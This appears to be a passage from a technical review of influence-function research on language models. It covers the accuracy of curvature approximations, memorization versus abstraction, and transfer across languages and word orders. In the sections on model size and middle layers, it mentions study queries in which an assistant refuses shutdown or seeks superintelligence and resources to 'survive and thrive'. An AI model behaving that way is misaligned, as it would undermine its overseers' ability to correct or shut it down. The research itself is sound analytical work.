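Hong and colleagues used networks small enough that they could compute the full Hessian and introduce the approximations one at a time. Their data were 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They varied the depth from 1 to 8 layers, the width from 16 to 128 units, and the training from 10 to 1,000 passes over the data. The largest network had roughly 10,000 parameters. For each setting, they trained about 5,000 models to compute the LDS.

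They measured the error of an approximate Hessian $\hat H$ by applying its inverse to training gradients $v_i$ and then multiplying by the true Hessian. If the approximation were perfect, this would return the original gradients. The error is the average relative squared difference:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert H\hat H^{-1}v_i-v_i\rVert^2}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}.$$

Across the settings, lower error generally went with higher LDS. The full Hessian was the best or close to it, followed by the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian without cross-layer terms, EK-FAC and K-FAC. For a network with 8 layers of 16 units, the table shows the percentage of the total increase in error and of the total fall in LDS that came from each step between the full Hessian and K-FAC.

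| Approximation step | Error, 10 passes | Error, 100 passes | Error, 1,000 passes | LDS loss, 10 passes | LDS loss, 100 passes | LDS loss, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.04 | 71.6 | 19.4 | 5.2 |
| Ignore links between layers | 6.7 | 12.6 | 8.3 | 13.1 | 26.3 | 47.0 |
| Kronecker directions (EK-FAC) | 29.6 | 26.8 | 50.7 | −2.3 | 30.4 | 8.7 |
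| Eigenvalues as products (K-FAC) | 60.2 | 58.1 | 41.0 | 17.6 | 24.0 | 39.2 |

K-FAC's eigenvalues were the largest source of error in six of the eight settings, accounting for up to 70 per cent of it. The exceptions were the network trained for 1,000 passes and the one with 64 units, where the Kronecker directions contributed slightly more. EK-FAC removes the eigenvalue error by remeasuring the curvature, which is a strong argument for using it over K-FAC. The other 30 to 65 per cent of the error remains in EK-FAC.

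The share of the error is a poor guide to the effect on attribution. K-FAC's eigenvalues accounted for only 18 to 46 per cent of the fall in LDS. After 10 passes, the Gauss-Newton step added less than 4 per cent of the error but caused 72 per cent of the fall. Under the PBRF interpretation this step isn't an error at all, because the exact formula for the PBRF contains the Gauss-Newton Hessian. In a network that has had little training, computing the PBRF more accurately would therefore not recover most of the lost LDS. (The −2.3 in the table means that a less accurate matrix gave a slightly higher LDS, which may be noise, since the uncertainty was considerable for short training runs and deep networks.)

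The approximations got worse as networks got deeper, because the links between layers were much stronger and the Kronecker directions overlapped less with the true eigenvectors. EK-FAC cannot correct either problem. Large language models have dozens of layers, though their large vocabularies may partly offset the stronger links between layers. Hong's team did not test transformers or convolutional networks.

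They also used no damping, and instead discarded every direction with a curvature below 0.0001 in absolute value. The lack of damping probably makes errors in the eigenvalues look more harmful than they are in language-model studies. For example, if the true curvature in some direction is 0.001 and K-FAC's estimate is 0.0001, the inverse is ten times too large without damping, but only 9 per cent too large with a damping of 0.01.

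### Improving EK-FAC's answer with an iterative solver

More computing time reduces the error of an iterative solver such as LiSSA, but EK-FAC's error stays the same once its matrices have been fitted. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives an upper bound on this error for an inverse-Hessian-vector product. The proof assumes that EK-FAC's matrix has the same eigenvectors as the true one, so the bound depends only on the difference between their eigenvalues. But if the eigenvectors were the same, EK-FAC's measured eigenvalues would equal the true ones and the error would disappear, apart from sampling noise. The bound therefore leaves out the main source of EK-FAC's error, which is the difference between its eigenvectors and the true ones.

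ASTRA, the algorithm that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from EK-FAC's answer and improves it step by step. Write $v$ for the query gradient and $u$ for the current estimate of $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$. Each step computes

$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\Big[(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,u_k-v\Big].$$

The term in square brackets is the amount by which the current estimate fails to solve the equation. $\tilde G_k$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian of a small random batch of training data, and the algorithm only needs its product with a vector. $P$ is EK-FAC's matrix, $\tilde\lambda$ is the damping added to it, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Without the factor $(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}$, the formula would be the same kind of iteration as LiSSA.

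EK-FAC can be used as a preconditioner for LiSSA. Dividing each step by EK-FAC's curvature makes the steps longer in flat directions, where LiSSA is slow, and shorter in steep ones, so that all directions converge at a similar rate. EK-FAC's errors affect how fast LiSSA converges, but it still converges to the solution for the true damped Gauss-Newton Hessian.

In the earlier example, EK-FAC left out an interaction of −8 and gave $(0.05,0.20)$ for the vector $(1,1)$. With exact products, no damping and $\alpha=1$, ASTRA's first step from zero gives the same answer. The second step gives $(0.13,0.28)$, the tenth gives $(0.32,0.69)$, and the twenty-first is within one per cent of the true answer, $(0.36,0.78)$. Without a preconditioner, the iteration takes about 70 steps to get that close, even though this matrix has only two directions with fairly similar curvature.

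Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on regression data, images and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using the same damping for both. ASTRA raised the LDS in almost every case. The LDS with ASTRA was about 0.5 in many cases, and averaging the influence scores over several independently trained models often raised it to 0.6.

The improvement was especially large for ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. EK-FAC influence functions had an LDS of 0.25, and ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6. Averaging helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC, so this gain doesn't come from better curvature estimates alone. EK-FAC is also at a disadvantage in convolutional layers, where it relies on two extra assumptions about how gradients vary across an image. It doesn't need these assumptions for the MLP layers of a transformer, so the result is not a good guide to how much a language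 model would gain.

ASTRA took 200 steps per query in most experiments and 300 for GPT-2, with 16 sequences per step. For GPT-2, that is 4,800 sequences per query, slightly more than the whole fine-tuning set. In a search of 10 million sequences like the one in 2023, running 300 steps for each of 100 queries would add 480,000 sequences, or only about 5%. It is not known whether 300 steps would be enough for a model with billions of parameters. ASTRA also loses part of EK-FAC's main advantage, since every new query needs its own run.

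The step size was easier to choose for ASTRA than for the plain iteration. On all four datasets compared, 0.01 was the best value tried for ASTRA, while the best value for the plain iteration ranged from 0.01 to 1. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

The extra accuracy probably helped because low-curvature directions matter, as discussed in connection with damping. In the experiment described there, on MNIST and FashionMNIST, Wang's team kept only directions whose curvature, according to EK-FAC, was above a threshold, which they lowered tenfold at a time from 0.1 to 0.00001. The LDS kept rising after the high-curvature directions had converged, as the solver made progress in the low-curvature ones. However, the experiment used a damping of only 0.0001, and low-curvature directions would matter less with the larger values in the main comparison.

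### When better curvature makes little difference

Some researchers have found little benefit from the eigenvalue correction, or from using curvature at all. Sindlinger and colleagues left the correction out of their November 2026 retraining study because it did not clearly improve attribution. They also cite fine-tuning experiments by Jaburi and colleagues (2025) in which scores without a curvature matrix often did as well as EK-FAC. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Hong and Wang, because the settings differ.

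One difference is the damping. When it is very large, the scores reduce to plain gradient similarity, as *Steering by Influence* also notes. The appropriate damping depends on how long the model was trained, because parameters take many steps to settle in flat directions and a short run leaves most of those directions unsettled. Wang and colleagues therefore set the damping in most experiments to roughly one divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of steps. For FashionMNIST this gave 0.0052 after 20 passes over the data, but 0.10 after three passes at a lower learning rate. With damping twenty times higher, an accurate curvature matrix improves the scores less, which may partly explain why curvature helps so little after a short fine-tuning run.

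Sindlinger's team also processed the gradients differently. They compressed them, multiplied them by the inverse square root of the curvature matrix, and scaled the results to length 1. Scaling removes some of K-FAC's errors. In the earlier example with two weights, a common and a rare training example had equal influence, but K-FAC made the rare one look nine times as influential. If we scale the gradients in the same way, the common example's correct score is 1.7 times the rare one's, but K-FAC makes the rare one's score 1.7 times the common one's. K-FAC still ranks the two examples wrongly, but its error in the ratio of their scores falls from a factor of nine to a factor of three.

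The accuracy needed also depends on how the scores are used. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* leaves out the eigenvalue correction because it uses the scores only to test whether a batch of prompts differs from a harmless one. Errors that affect both batches equally largely cancel in that comparison. They don't cancel in this way when a study interprets the individual documents at the top of a ranking.

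Errors from sources other than the curvature approximation can also limit the LDS. On FashionMNIST, ASTRA's advantage became much larger when Wang's team averaged over several models, which suggests that the randomness of training had obscured it. In retraining tests on small models, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* found that EK-FAC and plain gradient similarity gave consistent results within each random seed.

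To measure how much EK-FAC could be improved on for a small language model, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and computed the LDS for 50 queries. EK-FAC scored 0.26. SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and approximates the curvature matrix for each, scored 0.39. MAGIC, which differentiates through every training step and needs no curvature approximation, scored 0.98. The curvature approximation causes only part of the gap between EK-FAC and MAGIC. The rest arises because EK-FAC uses only the final model and assumes that training has converged, and a more accurate inverse curvature matrix would not correct that error.

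## Do language models recite their training text or abstract from it?

If a model copied an answer from one document, that document should have a very high influence score and share the answer's wording, whereas if the model learned something general from thousands of documents, each should have a small score, and the highest-ranked ones should share the answer's subject or method. For ordinary assistant answers, Grosse and colleagues found many small contributions and no clear copying. The top texts usually shared a theme with the answer in their 52-billion-parameter model, but often shared only words with it in their 810-million-parameter model.

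### How concentrated influence is

Grosse and colleagues scanned about 5 million training sequences with the 52-billion-parameter model to see how quickly high influence scores become rare. They fitted several standard distributions to the 500 highest scores for each of eight queries. A power law fitted best for most queries. Under a power law, a tenfold rise in the score makes sequences rarer by the same factor, however high the score already is. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries, including the one about what water is composed of.

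The exponent $\alpha$ of a power law determines how heavy the tail is. They give exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57 for three queries and conclude that these scores have infinite variance. That is correct if $\alpha$ is the exponent of the density $p(x)$, which describes how common each score is:

$$p(x)\propto x^{-\alpha},\qquad P(\text{score}>x)=\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)}.$$

Here $x_{\min}$ is the score at which the tail begins. The paper's printed formula has $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha-1$ in the second expression, which would make the variance finite for any exponent above 2. But the paper's rule for which averages are infinite fits only the version with $\alpha-1$, so the printed $\alpha$ is probably a mistake.

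For the shutdown query, with an exponent of 2.28, a score ten times higher is about 19 times rarer. Infinite variance means the average squared score does not converge as more sequences are scanned, because much larger scores keep appearing. If the same law held outside the scanned text, searching ten times as many sequences would raise the highest score about sixfold.

Influence is also concentrated in a small share of the sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent had between 12 and 52 per cent of all positive influence, depending on the query. This is highly uneven, but 1 per cent of 5 million sequences is still 50,000. The researchers suspect that the calculation understates the concentration because it ignores negative scores. If many sequences raise or lower the answer's probability more or less at random, their effects largely cancel, but counting only the increases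 makes their share of the influence look large.

The size of the scores is more direct evidence against copying from a few texts. A score of 1 means that adding one copy of the sequence to the training set would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. This assumes the printed scores already include the factor $1/N$ from the influence formula. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries.

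A typical completion needs a much larger total than that. If it has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, its log-probability is about −35. Even if each training sequence contributed 0.1, it would take some 350 sequences to account for 35 units. This calculation is crude because it adds up first-order estimates over a large range, and the absolute size of the scores depends on the damping. Still, the gap is large enough that one or two of the scanned sequences are unlikely to have produced the completion.

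### The memorization check

Grosse and colleagues also looked for copying directly by comparing many assistant answers with training text selected by the TF-IDF filter. The filter favours shared words, so it should make copying easier to find. Apart from famous quotations and prompts designed to elicit memorized text, they found no clear case in which an answer reproduced a whole sentence or followed the flow of ideas in a whole paragraph.

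This result means little unless influence functions can detect copying. To test this, the researchers chose six famous passages that the assistant could complete, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*, and scanned unfiltered training text. For every passage, the 100 most influential sequences all contained a nearly identical version of it, in models of all four sizes.

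A low influence score does not rule out recitation. The top sequence for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452 in the largest model, but the top sequence for the recited *Anna Karenina* quotation scored only 0.009, lower than for many answers that the model did not copy. One likely reason is that the quotation occurs in so many documents that no single copy has much influence. Another is that the gradient of a completion's log-probability shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of every token. Small scores are therefore evidence against dependence on a few documents, but not against recitation of text the model has seen many times, which has to be checked by reading the top-ranked sequences.

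The check also covers only the easiest kind of memorization to detect. Famous passages occur many times in a web corpus, so even a partial scan will find copies. A passage that occurs once could easily be missing from the scanned text. The researchers add that the model may have memorized sequences in subtler ways they could not detect. The larger model behind the assistant might also have memorized text the four smaller ones had not.

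### Small and large models compared

The evidence that larger models abstract more comes mainly from comparing the most influential training texts for the same query across models of different sizes. The table shows the examples that Grosse and colleagues printed for four queries, with influence scores in brackets.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant rejects a deal that would trade some harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment about online misinformation that contains the phrase "race to the bottom", as the answer does (0.681) | An article on designing goals for AI agents so that they avoid damage (0.126) |
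| An assistant gives a joke account of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada | A post about a Grammy nomination for Nickelback, a band named in the answer (2.570) | A comic piece about Brexit on a Scottish island (0.096) |
| An assistant works out how many clips Natalia sold in two months | A legal text about clips in an elevator accident (0.411) | A passage that works out the average number of friends in a group (0.081) |
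| Code for binary search, with letters in place of meaningful names | A sequence that repeats the letters A, B and C (0.149) | Binary search written in Java with ordinary names (0.015) |

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. The letters in the query hide most clues about the code's purpose, so a model that links the query to the Java version must be using the algorithm's structure to some extent.

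The researchers selected these examples, and not always from the top of the ranking. For the clips problem, they skipped five sequences for the small model that mostly repeated tokens such as "add". For the large model, they printed the second-ranked sequence and put the top one, a worked trigonometry problem, in an appendix. They chose the Java program because they found it interesting, although it ranked only third even after excluding the sequences marked as spurious. The two above it were also code, and one was a sorting algorithm. The small model's top 100 for this query also contained real code, but it was less closely related to binary search.

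The parody query provides better evidence because the description covers the top 50 sequences for each model. In the small model, all 50 shared keywords with the query, such as "Nickelback" or "ball-in-a-cup", but had no deeper connection to it. In the large model, the top 50 contained political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures or cartoon characters. The same shift appeared when the researchers translated queries into other languages. English training text influenced the translations more in larger models.

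Simple factual queries did not show this change. For the query about how inflation is measured, the top sequences often contained the term "Consumer Price Index" even for the smallest model.

The scores in the table are also 5 to 27 times lower for the large model, possibly because its answer depends less on any single text. But the researchers set the damping separately for each model, so the absolute scores are not strictly comparable.

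Another complication is that the small model did not write these answers. The influence calculation only estimates which documents would make them more probable under that model. An unlikely token contributes a larger gradient than a likely one, so if the small model gives "ball-in-a-cup" a low probability, a document containing that phrase may rank highly just because it raises that probability. Some of the word matching may therefore reflect the answer's low probability under the small model rather than how that model produces its own answers. Comparing the models on answers that each had written would help separate these explanations.

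Grosse and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Surge AI to get other readers' views. The workers, who knew nothing about the experiment or where the texts came from, read seven often-used queries with the top few sequences for each model size. They summarized the sequences and explained how they related to the query. They found most of the sequences relevant, which makes it less likely that the researchers imagined the connections. However, people can often find a link between two texts when asked for one. The workers also saw only top-ranked sequences, so the study does not show how often they would have found random text relevant.

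### The middle layers

When the assistant in the 52-billion-parameter model role-played a dangerous AI, the influence on its answers came mostly from the middle layers, as it did for mathematics, code and translation, but some came from the lower and upper layers.

When Grosse and colleagues calculated influence from one third of the layers at a time, the middle third tended to give the most abstract matches, as it did for the inflation query. In another query, an assistant is asked about its goals and answers that it wants to become superintelligent and gain resources in order to "survive and thrive". The top sequence for the upper third was a management text about organizations that "survive and thrive", and for the lower third it was a passage about fake video that contained the word "superintelligent". For the middle third, it was an essay on why a machine with a fixed goal would try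 to disable its off switch.

The paper gives full results for only this query and the one about inflation. The reranking covered only the 10,000 sequences with the highest scores across all layers, so a sequence with a high score in the middle layers but a low total score would be missing.

In the 810-million-parameter model, influence for mathematics and code had no clear pattern across layers. The researchers suggest that this reflects the smaller model's weaker grasp of these subjects. If so, the model's limited general knowledge of mathematics and code would explain both the layer results and the matches in the table.

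### Procedures and facts

When researchers read only a few top documents, their conclusions depend heavily on which ones they select and how they interpret them. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used a more systematic test based on the scores of every document they scanned. They applied EK-FAC to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million documents from every stage of pretraining. Each document was 512 tokens long, for a total of about 2.5 billion tokens.

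Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. In the mathematical questions, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic, the larger one solved linear equations, and both found the slope of a line through two points. The researchers used only kinds of problem that a model could solve at least 80 per cent of the time. They took the answers from versions of the models fine-tuned to follow instructions, but calculated the curvature and the document gradients with the pretrained versions. The study therefore leaves out anything the fine-tuning data contributed.

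For each pair of questions, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two lists of 5 million influence scores. If a model finds slopes by a general method, a document that teaches the method should help with every slope question, whatever the numbers, and the two lists should be similar. If the model instead looks up each answer separately, a document that helps with one question should usually not help with another.

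The scores for many pairs of mathematical questions of the same kind were positively correlated. The correlations were strongest for slope questions in the 35-billion-parameter model. Most pairs of factual questions and most pairs of mathematical questions of different kinds had no correlation.

Questions of the same kind also look alike, which could produce a correlation without any shared method. To test this, Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that resembled the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. Most of these showed no correlation. Individual examples suggested that the procedure explained most of the similarity between mathematical questions, and the layout of the working explained some of it.

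The researchers also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. Another language model flagged possible matches, which they checked by hand.

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

When the researchers searched a random part of the collection, they found documents outside the top 500 that contained the result of an intermediate step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a full answer for only one. For example, a document containing "7 − 4 = 3" could be available and still have little influence on a calculation that used this step. This makes the difference between the rows more informative than it would be if the scanned documents contained no answers to the mathematical questions.

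The difference between the columns is harder to interpret, because most of the factual questions differed between the two models and the larger model's were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. The lower figure for the larger model is therefore weak evidence that larger models depend less on documents containing the answer.

Documents that ranked highly for the slope questions often explained how to find a slope. Documents giving the method as code or as a formula appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line. The same few of these documents came up repeatedly, with 18 different ones for the smaller model and only 8 for the larger.

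Code was important for all three kinds of mathematical question. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, were about ten times as common near the top of the rankings as in the training data, and other sources of code were about twice as common. Both were also overrepresented at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that made the answers less likely. Code therefore strongly affects mathematical answers, but these results don't show that adding more of it to the training data would improve them.

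Ruis and colleagues divided each influence score by the completion's negative log-probability, so that they could compare questions without long or surprising answers automatically scoring higher. On this scale, documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. Total influence also varied less across mathematical questions. For a factual question, chance largely determined whether the sample included a highly influential document. Both differences were larger in the 35-billion-parameter model, and they remained when the comparison used only questions that the two models shared.

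In the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated for mathematical questions than for factual ones, the opposite of what we would expect if facts come from a few specific documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also say the result may be noise, since the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was completely unrelated to that question.

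"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" considers another explanation for its findings. The models might have learned each calculation from rare documents missing from the 2.5 billion sampled tokens, in which case the top documents would only be the most influential of a set that mattered little. The paper considers this unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant, the scores were correlated across questions, and the control questions mostly did not show this correlation. It would also be strange for a model to retrieve subtractions of small numbers from rare texts. The argument is convincing for these simple problems, but the study did not test harder ones or other kinds of reasoning.

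### Later evidence on model size

Several later studies in this area compare language models of different sizes, and their results suggest that the effect of size depends on what the model has learned. No later study in this area covers the full range from 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

When answering factual questions, larger models depend more on text that contains the fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same web text. It used TrackStar, an influence method that compresses the gradients and scales them to the same length. For each of 5,415 facts, it ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences by influence. Sentences that established the fact ranked higher in larger models and rose in rank as training went on. Because every model was tested on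 the same questions, this is better evidence about size than the two percentages from Ruis and colleagues.

Even so, many influential texts did not contain the fact. The study searched the 8-billion-parameter model's whole training set and looked separately at facts whose two entities occurred together in 100 to 1,000 passages. Nearly 40 per cent of the top ten passages for these facts established the fact, and about another 40 per cent at least partly matched one of the names involved. The larger models' top texts were more relevant to the query for facts, parody and mathematics alike, but for facts they were closer to a specific statement, while for parody or mathematics they were closer to a general theme or method.

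Small models can also generalize beyond shared words, at least in grammar. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained five models with 67 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They used EK-FAC to find the sentences that most strengthened a model's preference for grammatical sentences over nearly identical ungrammatical ones. For example, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is grammatical, but the same sentence with "herself" is not. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contained the phenomenon and kept the 60,000 most influential of the rest.

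These sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random sentences of similar length and word frequency did, with average BM25 scores 1.15 to 1.33 times as high. But they met some of the structural conditions for the phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. Dai and colleagues then retrained the models without these sentences. For all 15 phenomena in all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed the random sentences, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores had a smaller effect.

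These models had about a twelfth as many parameters as the model in which Grosse and colleagues found mainly word matches, so small size alone cannot explain those matches. The type of query probably matters too. Dai and colleagues combined more than 300 sentence pairs into each query, which averages out the effect of individual words. The two sentences in each pair also share most of their words, so much of the effect of those words cancels. Dai and colleagues also adjusted the scores so that sentences with large gradients did not dominate. When the query is a single long answer with several unusual words, nothing similar limits the effect of those words.

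Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, using a larger model for the largest amounts of text. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the top ten sentences contained the exact construction less often as scale increased, and related constructions more often. A related sentence might be "the boy hurt his knee". For the other three grammatical phenomena they studied, the share of exact matches changed little.

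They see the result for reflexives as consistent with more abstraction at larger scale, but they trained each model only once and say their results may not extend to larger models. A falling share of exact matches could also mean that the influence scores became less accurate.

Other evidence suggests that training data affects small and large models in much the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and measured their losses on six test sets. The datasets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for the 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much compute. This was true even on some tests where the small model did no better than guessing. Agreement was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering benchmarks, especially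 for the smallest models.

This does not contradict the shift from shared words to shared themes, because Khaddaj and colleagues compared whole datasets. Two models could both improve with more Wikipedia text while learning from different articles. Khaddaj and colleagues did compare individual training examples for image classifiers, and found that the most helpful and most harmful images overlapped considerably across model sizes. They made no such comparison for language models, and their largest language model was slightly smaller than the smallest one Grosse and colleagues studied, which had 810 million parameters.

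## Does learning carry over between languages and word orders?

If the texts that influence a larger model resemble the query more in theme than in wording, an English text should also influence an answer in another language. Grosse and colleagues found signs of this in a very small test in 2023. They also found that a training sentence had little influence on a query that stated the same fact in the opposite order.

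### English text and Korean or Turkish answers

The language test used the query in which an assistant refuses to be shut down and the query "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". For each of the four models, the researchers took the ten English training sequences with the most influence on each English query. They then translated both queries into Korean and Turkish by hand and measured the influence of the same ten sequences on the translations.

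In the model with 810 million parameters, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence rose gradually with model size.

The test used only two queries and two languages, which is too few for a general conclusion. It also covered only English sources, so it doesn't show whether English text influences a Korean answer more or less than Korean text does. The ten sequences also differed from model to model. The smallest model's top sequences for the shutdown query shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query, and those words disappear in translation. The rise in influence across languages may therefore reflect the same shift from shared words to shared themes, rather than being separate evidence for it.

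### Later evidence on sharing between languages

Three months before the Toronto and Anthropic study, Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, used attribution to study XLM-R, a multilingual text model. They fine-tuned it on three classification tasks, with 2,000 examples in each of five languages. They used TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over several saved versions of the model and uses no curvature matrix.

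For most languages, many of the 100 most influential training examples came from other languages. Even when one language had twice as much data as each of the others, over half of its top examples were in a different language. Korean was the exception and depended mainly on its own data. Retraining the model without the top examples made it less confident in its answers, so the scores did identify examples that mattered.

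Classification makes it easier for a model to share what it learns across languages, because the model chooses between the same few labels in every language. Choenni and colleagues suspected that models might share less when they generate text. Training on an English document can make a Korean answer more likely only if it raises the probability of tokens the document doesn't contain.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, explain how this can happen by splitting the effect of learning one token on the prediction of another into two parts. The direct part is large only if the two predictions involve the same vocabulary tokens. The indirect part passes through the weights that turn the model's internal state into token scores, and it can connect different tokens.

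They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They mixed Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish translations of English questions into a pool of candidates and checked whether each method could find the translations.

| Method | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| HyperINF, an influence-function method | 69.4% | 37.0% |
| Direct part only | 48.8% | 44.5% |
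| Direct and indirect parts | 62.5% | 60.0% |

The indirect part helped on both sets, as the explanation predicts. HyperINF did best on one set and worst of the three attribution methods on the other, so its reliability across languages depends heavily on the material. Finding a translation shows only that two texts have similar gradients, not that the model learned something in one language and used it in another.

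*Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence for shared machinery. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, saved 200 checkpoints during training, and tested each one on translating single words. At first the model mostly copied words from the prompt. After about 11 billion tokens, it began to translate between words that share no tokens, such as words in different scripts.

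To find out where this ability develops, they combined the finished model's lower and upper layers with the middle layers of earlier versions. With middle layers from about halfway through training, the combined model already reached 90 per cent of the final model's accuracy. The middle layers had therefore learned most of what translation requires before the model could make full use of it. (Final accuracy was only 32 per cent, and training had not converged.)

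Körner and colleagues also used an attribution method that traces predictions to both training data and parameters. They warn that its scores do not show what would happen if the data or model changed, so they tested some of the scores by intervening. The method linked copying to certain attention weights in the lowest three layers, and doubling those weights nearly tripled the rate of copying in the final model.

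Studies that look inside models without tracing training data mostly agree that languages share representations. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) found that, in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences, models first form representations close to English for words that carry meaning, then translate them. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) suggests that the shared representations may be of concepts instead of English words, though the concepts are probably biased towards English. Other languages can also affect English representations. *Double Trouble* (2026) found in 32 comparisons that learning a second language changed how models arrange English concepts by more than the usual variation between training runs.

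### Facts cross between languages less easily

A model can share representations between languages and still fail to use a fact it learned in one language when asked in another. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested this by changing the training data, which gives more direct evidence than an influence score. They continued training a 572-million-parameter model, previously trained on English, on Persian text from which they had removed every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 chosen facts. They then asked the model in Persian to pick the right answer from five similar options.

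Accuracy in Persian was 32 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for a model trained on the full Persian text. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no difference. In Persian, the model got 39.9 per cent right of the facts it knew in English and 24.4 per cent of those it didn't. Before any Persian training, these figures were 27.5 and 24.1 per cent, so the wider gap after training is a sign of real but limited transfer.

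Transfer depended heavily on how often the English text had mentioned a subject. Subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions hardly transferred, while transfer reached 51 per cent for those with one to ten million. The composition of water is among the most common facts in English text, so it was a favourable choice for the 2023 test.

This model was smaller than any that Grosse and colleagues used, so its weak transfer fits their trend. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) fits it less well. It compared models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that larger ones were more accurate but gained little in consistency or transfer between languages. However, it measured whether a model answers the same question the same way in two languages, whereas the influence test measured whether particular English texts make a given answer more likely. A model could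 improve on one measure without improving much on the other.

Success within each language also doesn't guarantee transfer between them. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) trained small models on invented facts, some stated in two languages and the rest in only one. Models that performed equally well when questioned in the language a fact was taught in could differ sharply when questioned in the other.

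### Synthetic sentences in two orders

The word-order finding began with the query about the first U.S. President. The most influential sequences all contained a phrase like "first President of the United States" and George Washington's name, consistently in that order.

To test whether order was the cause, Grosse and colleagues wrote synthetic training sentences and calculated their influence. The formula needs only a sentence's gradient, so it can score text that was never in the training set. They used two invented facts, which the model could not already know. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". The other gave the composition of an imaginary substance, gleem, and ended with its two ingredients, hydrogenium and oxium. They wrote six groups of sentences for each fact.

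| Synthetic sentences | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the same meaning and the answer at the end | Consistently high |
| Answer removed | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | Reduced |
| Unrelated to the query | Near zero |
| Order reversed, with the answer first | Much lower |
| Answer first, with the rest of the fact removed | About the same as with the order reversed |

The first and third groups show that the model responded to more than matching words, because rewording a sentence did little harm compared with changing its meaning.

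The last two groups show where a reversed sentence's remaining influence comes from. The reversed sentence "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" still had some influence on the query, but deleting the part about the presidency left that influence unchanged, so it must have come from the name alone. Judging by influence functions, the reversed sentence made the name more likely without linking it to the office. Real facts gave similar results.

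### Translation from English to Mandarin

The same asymmetry appeared in translation. One query was an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation. In most of the 100 most influential sequences, English also came before Mandarin. According to the researchers' summary, swapping the two languages in these sequences reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten.

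The printed example's score fell by less, from 0.116 with English first to 0.030 with Mandarin first, a factor of about four. However, the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020. If we subtract this from both scores, the part that depends on pairing the two languages falls from 0.096 to 0.010, a factor of nearly ten.

The way the sequences were chosen probably exaggerates the drop. The researchers started with sequences that had some of the highest scores in their original order, so almost any change would tend to lower those scores. The invented facts are better evidence because the researchers wrote those sentences themselves instead of picking them for their high scores.

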